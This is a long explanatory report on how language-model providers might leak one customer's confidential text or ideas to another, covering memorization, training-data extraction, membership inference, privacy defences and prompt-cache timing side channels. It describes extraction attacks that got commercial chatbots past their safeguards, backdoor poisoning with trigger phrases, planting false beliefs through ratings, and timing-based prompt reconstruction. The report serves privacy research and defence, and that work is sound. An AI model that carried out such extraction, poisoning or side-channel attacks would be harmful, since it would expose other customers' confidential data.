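A 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues measured how model size, repetition and prompt length affect memorization, using a sample that deliberately included many repeated texts. The share of sequences that could be extracted rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, and it rose steadily with repetition. The largest model, with six billion parameters, completed 33% of the sequences when prompted with 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when prompted with 450. In a random sample of its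 training data, the same model had memorized at least 1%.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a commercial chatbot, ChatGPT, would reveal text from its training data. At first it seemed to reveal almost none. The researchers then found a way to make it stop behaving like a chatbot, and with $200 of queries they recovered more than 10,000 training examples. They estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. Training ChatGPT to be a polite assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. The attack did not work on any other production model they tested, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

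OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers identified training text by matching ChatGPT's output against nine terabytes of text from the web. A private prompt would not have been in that collection, so if ChatGPT had repeated a customer's confidential memo, this method would have counted it as original writing.

### How much the newer models hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the most a model can store. They trained models on random data, which contains no general patterns, so anything the models learned from it had to be memorized. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts.

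The figure allows a rough calculation for Alder. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. If the model divided its capacity evenly, a 5,000-token report would get about ten bits, enough to store three random digits. *Hubble* (2025) showed this dilution in its core experiment, which inserted the same kinds of text into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

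But models don't divide their capacity evenly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely.

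Books can also be extracted from commercial models, despite their safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four systems in August and September 2025. In their best runs they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. With most other books and settings they recovered 10% or less. Harry Potter probably appears in the training data many times, in copies, quotations and fan sites. The novel *Killer Instinct* was also in Llama's training data, but the 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues found almost no trace of it in the model. Alder's report is far more like *Killer Instinct* than Harry Potter, because it is unlikely to have been widely copied or quoted.

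The 2026 study also shows that matching text can be mistaken for memorization. It tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 written afterwards. The model correctly continued 7.54% of the old passages for ten tokens, compared with 1.84% of the new ones, which it could not have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary predictability. Over 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single passage that turned out to contain older text. If Birch's plan shares a ten-token phrase with Alder's report, the match is very weak evidence that the model repeated Alder's text. A shared run of 50 tokens would be hard to explain without a common source, though that source might be a public document both firms had used.

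A firm that has no matching output might try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a given text, such as the firm's report, was in its training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest known methods to models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern models train on too much data for membership inference to work reliably on an average text. Alder could probably not use it to show that a model was trained on its report.

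In all of these studies, researchers try hard to extract text, whereas Birch only wants a product plan. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared ordinary use with extraction attacks on three open models and checked every output against the full training data. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% of the answers consisted entirely of a copied passage of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 0.14% to 0.52% did. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did under attack, but the copied text was mostly software licenses, code and templates that appear many times in the training data.

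### Customer text enters late in training

The books and web pages in these studies were pretraining data. Customer conversations are more likely to be used in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, where the datasets are much smaller and the dilution calculation above no longer holds. The main fine-tuning set for OLMo 2 had 939,000 examples. Many developers fine-tune by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the finished model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of at least 2 bits per parameter in one such adapter. At that rate, an adapter with ten million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, enough for several novels.

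In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed that open models repeat material from these late stages. They generated many samples from OLMo 2 and used a program that scores similarity of meaning to find the closest matches in its fine-tuning data. One generated maths problem had the same question, answer and working as a training example, but different wrong options. It scored 0.986 out of 1 for meaning and 0.699 for wording, which is below the usual threshold for counting a text as memorized. They estimate that matching by wording undercounts such cases at least tenfold. They also found that models repeat data from reinforcement learning. Some of these near-copies may be predictable variations on a common type of problem, since the study did not compare them with similar problems outside the training data. The method depends on access that customers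 of closed models normally don't have.

Repetition within a fine-tuning set again determines much of what a model memorizes. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared sequences that a model had learned in similar ways, only some of which it had memorized. In one group of mathematical texts, the typical memorized sequence had an overlap score of about 4,700 with the rest of the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 for the typical sequence that was not memorized.

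Further training can also make a model more likely to reveal data it memorized earlier. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, started with models that had memorized email addresses but rarely gave them out. After further training on facts that contained no personal data, the models gave out more of the addresses. The increase was largest in the biggest model, with 671 billion parameters. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) found a similar effect from fine-tuning, but only in models that had seen the private data before. A provider that tests a model for customer data and finds none would therefore have to test again after each update.

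### A text that one firm typed once

The experiments that varied repetition give the best guide to Alder's risk.

| System | Training data | Few appearances | Many appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Compose | A billion sequences | Once: no measurable trace | 10,000 times: noticeably likelier, but not extractable |
| GPT-2, largest version | 40 gigabytes, read about 12 times | 17 or fewer: none of the tested addresses came out | 33 or more: all of them came out |
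| Small translation model | 100,000 sentence pairs | Once: about 1,000 times likelier than chance | 4 times: fully memorized |

If Alder's report appears once among trillions of tokens, a later model will very probably not reproduce it. Even if the model could, Birch's ordinary request for a product plan would be unlikely to elicit it. The risk is higher if the provider fine-tunes on a small set of conversations, as the table's last row suggests. Larger models also memorize more, and the models in the table are tiny by current standards, so it can't provide exact thresholds for today's models.

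The report may also appear in the training data more than once. Every new question in a chat resends the earlier text, so twenty questions about the report could add twenty copies if the provider stores each request separately and does not remove duplicates. Her colleagues may paste in other drafts. Firms usually repeat shorter text most often, such as a project's code name, a customer's name or the standard heading on test documents. Carlini and colleagues noted in the GPT-2 study that a company may mention an unreleased product many times in private and still want the name kept secret. Alder's code name for the self-ordering refrigerator, which fifty employees typed over a year, is more likely to leak than the test results.

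A rival would be more likely to get another customer's text by trying to extract it, especially if they could prompt the model with part of the original. Someone who had left Alder for Birch might remember how Alder's test reports begin, and the 2022 study found that models repeat more text when given longer openings.

### The Amazon and Samsung reports

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a production model learning one customer's private prompt in training and repeating it to another customer. Neither of the two 2023 reports often cited as examples shows this.

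In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT opened to the public, Business Insider described internal messages in which an Amazon lawyer told employees not to give it confidential information. She warned that OpenAI might train later versions on what they typed, and said she had already seen answers that closely matched Amazon material. Business Insider published no comparison of the texts, and the messages did not show that the material had come from an employee's prompt. Public code, technical documentation or interview questions that former candidates had posted online would explain a resemblance more easily, and a short match can occur by chance.

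Samsung's case was better documented, but it concerned what employees entered into ChatGPT. Korean media reported in spring 2023 that employees of its semiconductor division had entered confidential material three times within about three weeks of getting permission to use the chatbot. Two had pasted in program code, and one had submitted a meeting record to get minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts and then, in May, banned such tools on company devices. It feared that it could not get the data back and that other users might see it, though no one reported that any had.

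The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that leakage of this kind is rare. The person who receives another firm's text may not recognize it, and the firm it came from has no reason to look for it in a stranger's chat. Only the provider can search its training data for the text, and providers have little incentive to publish what they find.

### What providers can do about it

The surest way to keep a model from repeating one customer's text to another is not to train it on customer text, which providers usually promise in their business terms. A provider that does train on it can reduce the risk in several ways.

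Removing duplicates from training data targets the main cause of memorization, but it works less well than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues compared two sizes of an open model, Pythia, each trained once with duplicate documents and once without. The versions trained without duplicates produced slightly more memorized text. In the smaller size, it made up 0.578% of their output, against 0.453% for the version trained with duplicates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorized sequences from a model's training data and retrained the model. It still completed more than 60% of them, probably because many were software licenses, which circulate in numerous slightly different versions. A filter for exact copies would likewise miss Alder's successive drafts.

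Filtering removes sensitive items such as names and account numbers before training. The 2018 study describes it as good practice but incomplete, because no filter covers every format or typing error. Like de-identification, filtering does not remove Alder's finding about door seals.

A provider can also block answers that match its training data. Barmina and colleagues built a tool that traces outputs through a 52-terabyte index, so such matching is possible on a large scale, though building the index took at least 60,000 hours of processor time. Blocking stops exact copies better than paraphrases, and determined users get around it. Ahmed and colleagues got two of the four commercial systems they tested to continue the Harry Potter text without trying to defeat the safeguards. To block customer data such as Alder's report, the provider would also have to keep a copy to compare answers with,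 but Alder wants that text deleted.

Differential privacy is the only method with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that the trained model be nearly the same whether or not any one record was in the data. Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

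With ε = 1, including Alder's report can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by capping how far each training example can move the weights, then adding random noise to mask any single example's contribution.

Carlini and colleagues tried this in 2018 on their small news model. Without differential privacy, the canary's exposure was 31 and they could extract it. With differential privacy, exposure fell to about 1 to 3, even when they added so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. But the model predicted text about 10% worse at the weakest setting and 44% worse at the strictest, and training took 10 to 100 times as long. These drawbacks have shrunk since then but remain substantial. When Google released VaultGemma, a differentially private model with a billion parameters, in September 2025, it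 said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If Alder's report turns up in twenty conversations and each conversation is a record, the protection for all twenty together weakens from ε to 20ε, and a factor of 2.7 becomes one of nearly 500 million. To protect a firm, the provider would have to treat everything the firm sent as a single record, which requires more noise. Still, differential privacy covers more than removing duplicates, filtering and blocking, which all look for particular strings. It limits a record's whole effect on the model, including what the model learns from it without keeping the words.

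## Can a model pass on an idea without repeating the text?

Birch could learn from a model trained on Alder's report that worn door seals cause most refrigerator breakdowns, even if the model used none of Alder's sentences. This would help Birch nearly as much as a copy, and the usual safeguards would probably miss it. De-identification would not remove the finding, and filters that block verbatim output let paraphrases through. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises to take steps to reduce the amount of personal information in training data. Such steps are imperfect even for personal details. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) reports that a patient's job, town and family history can still reveal sensitive facts. A filter that removed Alder's finding would have to remove the technical content that makes a conversation useful for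 training.

Learning ideas without keeping the words is also much of the purpose of training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that ChatGPT does not copy and paste by comparing it to a teacher who, after long study, can explain concepts without reproducing the original materials. By the same comparison, a model that had learned from Alder's test report could explain its findings without reproducing its text.

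*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) documented AI models reusing earlier methods in new words. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for borrowed methods in 50 AI-written research papers and proposals, then checked the suspected cases with the original researchers. In 24% of the documents, the method matched earlier work step by step or borrowed heavily from it. One proposal called a published paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", and the rest of its method also matched the paper's. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, traced none of the confirmed cases to its source. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the matches when given both the source paper and the disguised copy, so the hard part was finding the source. If the source were a private report, only the AI provider and the report's owner could search for it.

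The source papers in this study were public, though, and the system behind most of the documents searched a database of papers and put the results into the model's context. The methods may have come from those results rather than the weights. The experts also knew they were looking for plagiarism, and in four cases the original authors lowered the scores by two points or more on a five-point scale.

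### Influence

For an idea, there may be no matching string to show that Alder's data made a difference. The alternative is to compare a model trained with the data against one trained without it. The influence of Alder's data on an answer is the change in that answer's probability:

influence = Pr[answer | trained with Alder's data] − Pr[answer | trained without it]

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so each probability is an average over many training runs.

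Leakage of an idea is often a matter of degree. Suppose that models trained without Alder's data propose a self-ordering door seal in 30% of their answers to Birch's question, and models trained with that data propose it in 33%. Alder's data then raises the rate by three percentage points. About one in eleven customers who received the proposal would not have received it without Alder's data, but nobody could say which ones.

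Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) made this comparison on a small scale in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. They trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models, which they compared with the other 300. Training on a report of a specific news event often clearly improved a model's predictions of that report. Training on a template text with many near-duplicates made little difference, because models trained without that copy had still seen others like it.

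The same problem would mislead Alder. If its staff discussed the door seals in twenty conversations, leaving out only one would show almost no influence. The comparison has to leave out everything Alder sent, but a provider that has separated the text from its customers' accounts may no longer know which text was Alder's.

Exact measurement is also impractical for a large commercial model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of removing an example from training as the gold standard, but says it is infeasible to compute exactly because the model would have to be retrained for each example. If Alder's conversations were used only in fine-tuning, the provider could repeat that stage with and without them, which would take much less computation than retraining the whole model.

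### What attribution methods can show

Data-attribution methods estimate influence without retraining the whole model for every example. The best known are influence functions, which estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. They use gradients. The gradient for a text lists how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that text. If the changes that reduce the error on Alder's report would also make Birch's answer likelier, the report gets a positive score:

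score = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(report)

L is the model's error on a text and ∇L is its gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 billion billion entries, and researchers use rough approximations instead. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists other approaches, such as following the model through its training or retraining it on random subsets of the data.

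Attribution methods can find the source of a specific, unusual fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test on data altered to contain false facts, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. For each altered fact, the researchers removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained the model. The retrained model gave fewer false answers when attribution methods had chosen the examples to remove than when simpler baselines had.

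The scores are less dependable on large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted data. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that suits their claim. In a dispute, the provider could do this more easily than Alder, because most of these methods need the weights and the training data, and Alder has neither.

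### How many texts it takes to teach a model something

Most of the useful evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant something in the training data and test for it afterwards. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an open model, OLMo, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times verbatim, and some ten times in different words. They then measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer in the original sentence, in a reworded sentence, and in one that combined several facts.

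Each exposure raised all three probabilities at once, and further training on other text lowered them again. The probability of the original sentence rose most and that of the combination least. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases but were forgotten faster, so after 2,000 training steps they had no clear advantage. With paraphrases, the gap between the original and the reworded sentence almost disappeared.

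*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found something similar in fine-tuning. Models trained on varied examples of a fact could apply it or combine it with other facts more accurately than models trained on one repeated statement. The latter often gave only approximately correct answers. Counting exact copies of a passage therefore understates the risk that a model will pass on the idea in it. Alder's staff are more likely to explain the door seals in twenty different ways than to paste the same paragraph twenty times.

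Three studies varied the number of texts for each new fact: *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) and *Believe It or Not* (2025).

| Study | What the researchers planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | Invented facts, in the pretraining of models with 360 million parameters | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose fastest over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000 |
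| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | 40 false facts, with 1 to 500 documents each, in training an 8-billion-parameter model | The rate at which the model accepted the facts was 8% with one document, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500 |
| *Believe It or Not* | False facts, in synthetic documents of about 500 tokens | Models typically adopted a fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents |

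Few firms would write that many texts about one finding. But these facts were invented or false, and some contradicted what the model had already learned, whereas Alder's finding is plausible. The number of documents also does not reliably predict whether a model will learn a particular fact. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding relevant documents does not guarantee learning, and that removing them does not always prevent it.

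Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how much the effect of a training example depends on what the model already tends to produce. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics in each run, then asked it for metaphors on those topics. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, such as time as a river, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the figure was 1% to 12%. One copy of a food metaphor ("Time is a sandwich") was not enough to establish it in the answers, but five to seven copies were. The training set was very small and training could repeat it up to fifteen times, so one example had far more influence than it would in a commercial system. Fortier and colleagues expect leaked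 data in real fine-tuning to reinforce existing patterns more than introduce new ones.

If that holds for product ideas, Alder's most original idea is the least likely to pass through a single conversation. An idea the model was already close to proposing is much easier to strengthen, but Alder would then find it very hard to tell leakage from convergence.

A model can also apply a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) tested 1,320 short texts and found that learning a new fact can "prime" a model to do this. Birch might then see Alder's finding in an answer to a question about something else.

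### Planted triggers and hidden traits

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set protects a model against a few malicious documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger while writing normally otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

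The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data, so a customer can be less sure that its text will disappear among trillions of tokens. But a trigger is much easier to plant than a research idea. The attackers wrote every document to teach the same response to a rare phrase, and little else in the training data competed with it. Alder's finding would compete with thousands of other texts about refrigerator faults.

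A planted trigger also does nothing until someone types it, and Birch would have no reason to type it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked planted behaviour through the later training stages and found that models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow range of behaviours and did not check whether those behaviours survive the full training of a commercial assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

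Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the original 2025 experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on this output. The student sometimes answered "cats" when asked about its favourite animal, although the numbers contained no references to cats that a filter could have removed. The effect appeared reliably with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, and also in an open model.

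The 2026 paper challenges how general this effect is, attributing it to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning with an adapter. The trait was also a broad preference that could affect all of the teacher's output. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model could pass on a specific finding about door seals through unrelated text.

### Planting an idea through ordinary use

The experiment closest to Alder's situation used only prompts and rating buttons. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, invented an animal called a "wag". They told a model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, say either that wags live in Africa or that no such species exists. They rated the false answer up and the true one down. They trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from this attack and the rest simulating ordinary feedback.

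The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the training and in 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attack prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?" When the researchers asked what a wag is without offering choices, the model gave its original answer. It gave the false description only in a preliminary run with 5,000 attack examples among 10,000, in 16% of its answers.

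The researchers had more success when they promoted something the model could already do. After 200 attack examples, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its open-ended programming answers. This fits the metaphor experiment, in which familiar images were much easier to strengthen than strange ones.

Hillel and colleagues used open models with seven billion parameters and simulated the users' logs. They note that commercial services may have safeguards they could not evaluate. No published experiment appears to have planted an idea in ordinary chats with a commercial service and tested a later version for it. *Train Once, Answer All* partly fills this gap. The researchers added chat conversations to pretraining data 1, 4 or 16 times, but they tested whether the model had memorized marker strings, not whether it had learned an idea.

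A provider could run the missing test by training a model on synthetic records that describe an invented engineering finding in varied words, then asking the model about the subject. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends adding realistic synthetic records to the training run of the model that the developer will release. The test would be only a rough guide to whether the model would pass on real customers' ideas, because, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* cautions, it is uncertain how well the recovery of a canary (a planted record) predicts the vulnerability of other records.

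### What providers learn from use

Information from customers can also improve a model without the provider training on their documents. This could happen in four main ways, and the evidence for each differs.

**Feedback signals.** OpenAI uses user feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, its coding and work tool, its research chief Mark Chen said, according to *your data never left your computer* (2026). Cursor also relies on such signals for its frequent updates to its coding assistant. The wag experiment shows that ratings can change what a model asserts as well as its style. If Alder's engineer rates a product plan highly, training on that rating could make the model more likely to suggest similar plans to Birch, but nobody has demonstrated this with a real customer's idea.

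In September 2026, during a dispute with two mathematicians over a proof, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the statement and asks what "used to improve model performance" means. In one of his examples, a company brainstorms new directions with ChatGPT, and six months later a competitor asks it what the company might do next.

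Suppose the model blames the compressor for most breakdowns, and Alder's engineer corrects it, saying that the door seals are at fault and explaining how the tests showed it. Her reply gives both the finding and a reason to prefer it to the model's answer, so it would make a very good training example. If she wrote it in a personal account and hadn't opted out, the exchange could enter training. There is no public evidence that one customer's correction has reached another customer this way. In the experiment with simulated bank customers, corrections helped a different model, but they reached it through a shared memory rather than through training.

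**New training tasks.** A provider could look at what users ask, notice that its model often fails to diagnose refrigerator faults, and pay engineers to write practice problems on them. Birch would then get better advice even though the model was never trained on Alder's text. OpenAI says data from conversations helps it "better understand user needs and preferences", which is consistent with this practice but does not show that it happens. No public evidence links a training task to a particular customer's work, so this route is only a possibility.

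Providers certainly compile usage statistics, and terms that rule out training do not necessarily prevent this. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used an automated system designed to protect privacy to analyse the use of Codex in both organizations' and personal accounts. They estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that users submitted. Among individual users, the share who had submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A provider could use similar statistics, broken down by subject, to learn which problems its customers consider worth a great deal of effort.

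Very little information may be enough to direct a provider's attention. OpenAI says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, after hearing a rumour that two problems of that rank had been solved. Its agents reached their resolution about 88 hours after the first agent started. A provider could get a similar hint from a sudden rise in long, difficult requests about one problem, although there is no public evidence that any provider has chosen a problem this way.

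## Can shared caches reveal what another customer asked?

A prompt cache could reveal something about Alder's request within minutes, far sooner than training could. But Birch would first need to have or guess the text Alder sent.

### How a prompt cache works

Before a model starts its answer, it computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt. With a long prompt, this causes much of the wait before the first word appears. The results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the provider can save the results for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second.

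A prompt cache can reuse earlier work only when a new prompt matches an earlier one from the first token. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "The quick brown fox jumps". A later prompt starting "The quick brown fox runs" shares its first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" shares nothing the cache can use because its first word differs.

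On most of its newer models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to cache a passage and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Sending the same long opening ten times therefore costs 2.15 times the price of sending it once without a cache, instead of ten times.

OpenAI's prompt cache saves the model's intermediate numbers, not the text, and the model still writes a new answer to each request. The cache therefore only makes the reply start sooner and cannot put Alder's idea into Birch's product plan.

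### What a fast reply gives away

Suppose a sensor maker sends the same confidential 5,000-token data sheet to two firms, Alder and Birch, and both use a provider that keeps one cache for all its customers. Birch wants to know whether a rival is considering the sensor.

| Time | Sender | Start of the prompt | Wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Alder | The data sheet | 0.9 seconds |
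| 10:04 | Birch | A new text of the same length | 0.9 seconds |
| 10:05 | Birch | The data sheet | 0.4 seconds |

The fast reply at 10:05 suggests that somebody else has recently sent the data sheet. Birch does not learn who sent it or what they asked about it, though it could make a good guess at the sender if only a few firms have a copy.

Birch cannot confirm the result by repeating the test, because its own request has put the data sheet in the cache and the next reply would be fast anyway. A single measurement is weak evidence, because network delays and server load also change the wait. In one test in *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), replies began after an average of 0.386 seconds when the cache held the opening and 0.428 seconds when it did not. In another, replies that should have been faster were slower on average, even though the provider's usage figures confirmed that the cache was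 working.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (*CacheSolidarity*, 2026) measured when the difference in response time between cached and uncached requests is large enough to detect. It grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared opening text, and it shrinks on faster chips. On a busy server, the time requests spend waiting in line hides it almost completely.

Who can run such a test depends on how widely the provider shares the cache. If each user has a separate cache, users can't learn anything about each other. If an organization shares one, an employee might discover what a colleague has been working on. Only a cache shared by all customers would let Birch test for Alder's text.

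### Guessing a text the attacker does not have

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to show that an attacker could reconstruct an unknown prompt by guessing one token at a time and timing the replies. In laboratory tests, the attack recovered tokens with 89% accuracy, using about 111 queries per token. At that rate, reconstructing Alder's 5,000-token report would take more than half a million queries.

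Gu and colleagues doubted that prompt extraction would work outside the laboratory. Their simulated attack ran without network delays, used knowledge of what the prompts were like and cleared the cache between measurements. On commercial services, they could not reliably detect one additional cached token. A single wrong token also makes every later guess fail. They did not rule out better attacks in the future.

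Commercial caches make guessing even harder because they match text in larger pieces. Microsoft requires the first 1,024 tokens to be identical, then extends the match in steps of 128. An attacker who knew the first 1,024 tokens of Alder's report would have to guess the next 128 all at once. Even with only two plausible choices for each token, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations.

A prompt is much easier to guess when the attacker already knows most of its text. If a software vendor's program starts every request with the same long instructions and then a customer's name, an attacker who knows the instructions only has to guess the name. Pennas and colleagues found personal details in 19% to 76% of the prompts in four public collections, depending on the collection. An ordinary language model could guess the hidden details in up to 52.5% of those prompts. This figure measures how predictable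 the details are, but it doesn't measure how often an attack on a real service would succeed.

Alder's finding about door seals is much harder to guess than a name. A rival who could guess it would already have the idea, though a cache hit could confirm that someone else was working on it.

### The audit of 17 providers

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested whether real providers shared caches between customers. They used one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. For comparison, the attacker also sent entirely new random prompts. Because the letters were random, another customer had almost certainly not sent the same text already.

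They collected 250 reply times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over t of [F_repeat(t) − F_new(t)]

F(t) is the share of replies that began within t seconds, and D is the largest gap between that share for repeated openings and for new prompts. If 80% of the replies to repeated openings began within half a second, but only 30% of the replies to new prompts did, the gap at half a second is 0.5. Without a cache, both kinds of reply should take equally long, so D should be close to zero. The researchers reported a cache only if chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times of each kind, the threshold for D is just under 0.3.

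They repeated the test, first with one user playing both parts, then with two users in the same organization, and then with unconnected users. They found caching at eight of the 17 providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of them: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organization, as did Anthropic's, and both companies had said so in their documentation.

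The test could miss a cache, as it did with DeepSeek, whose reply times did not reveal the one it was using. For most of the caches the researchers found, an attacker trying to tell whether each reply was cached or new would have had a precision of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Precision fell towards 0.5 when the prompts were short.

The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

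### What the main providers promise now

OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft all document limits on sharing, and so does Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

| Service | Who can share a cache | How long saved results last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | One organization | At least 30 minutes by default on newer models; at most 24 hours |
| Anthropic, its own API and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace within an organization | 5 minutes by default or 1 hour, renewed by use |
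| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or managed by Google | One organization | The same |
| Google Cloud, automatic cache | One project | Up to 24 hours, usually less |
| Microsoft Azure | One subscription, as stated for the in-memory cache | 5 to 10 minutes without use, or up to 24 hours with extended storage |

Cache expiry protects customers less than it used to. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it said it usually cleared saved results after 5 to 10 minutes without use and always within an hour. A rival may now have most of a day, rather than minutes, to guess what another customer asked.

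If Alder and Birch have separate accounts with any of these providers, neither should be able to test for the other's text. Fahey's tests in late 2025 support this for OpenAI and for Groq and Fireworks, which host open models. Firms that use smaller hosts may want to ask whether customers' caches are isolated, because isolation is optional in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. Its developers added the option after researchers reported the timing leak as a security flaw.

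### Accounts that many customers share

Cache isolation between organizations fails when many customers' requests go through one organization's account. Fahey tested this with OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers. By default, OpenRouter passes requests on under its own account, so a provider treats all OpenRouter users as one customer.

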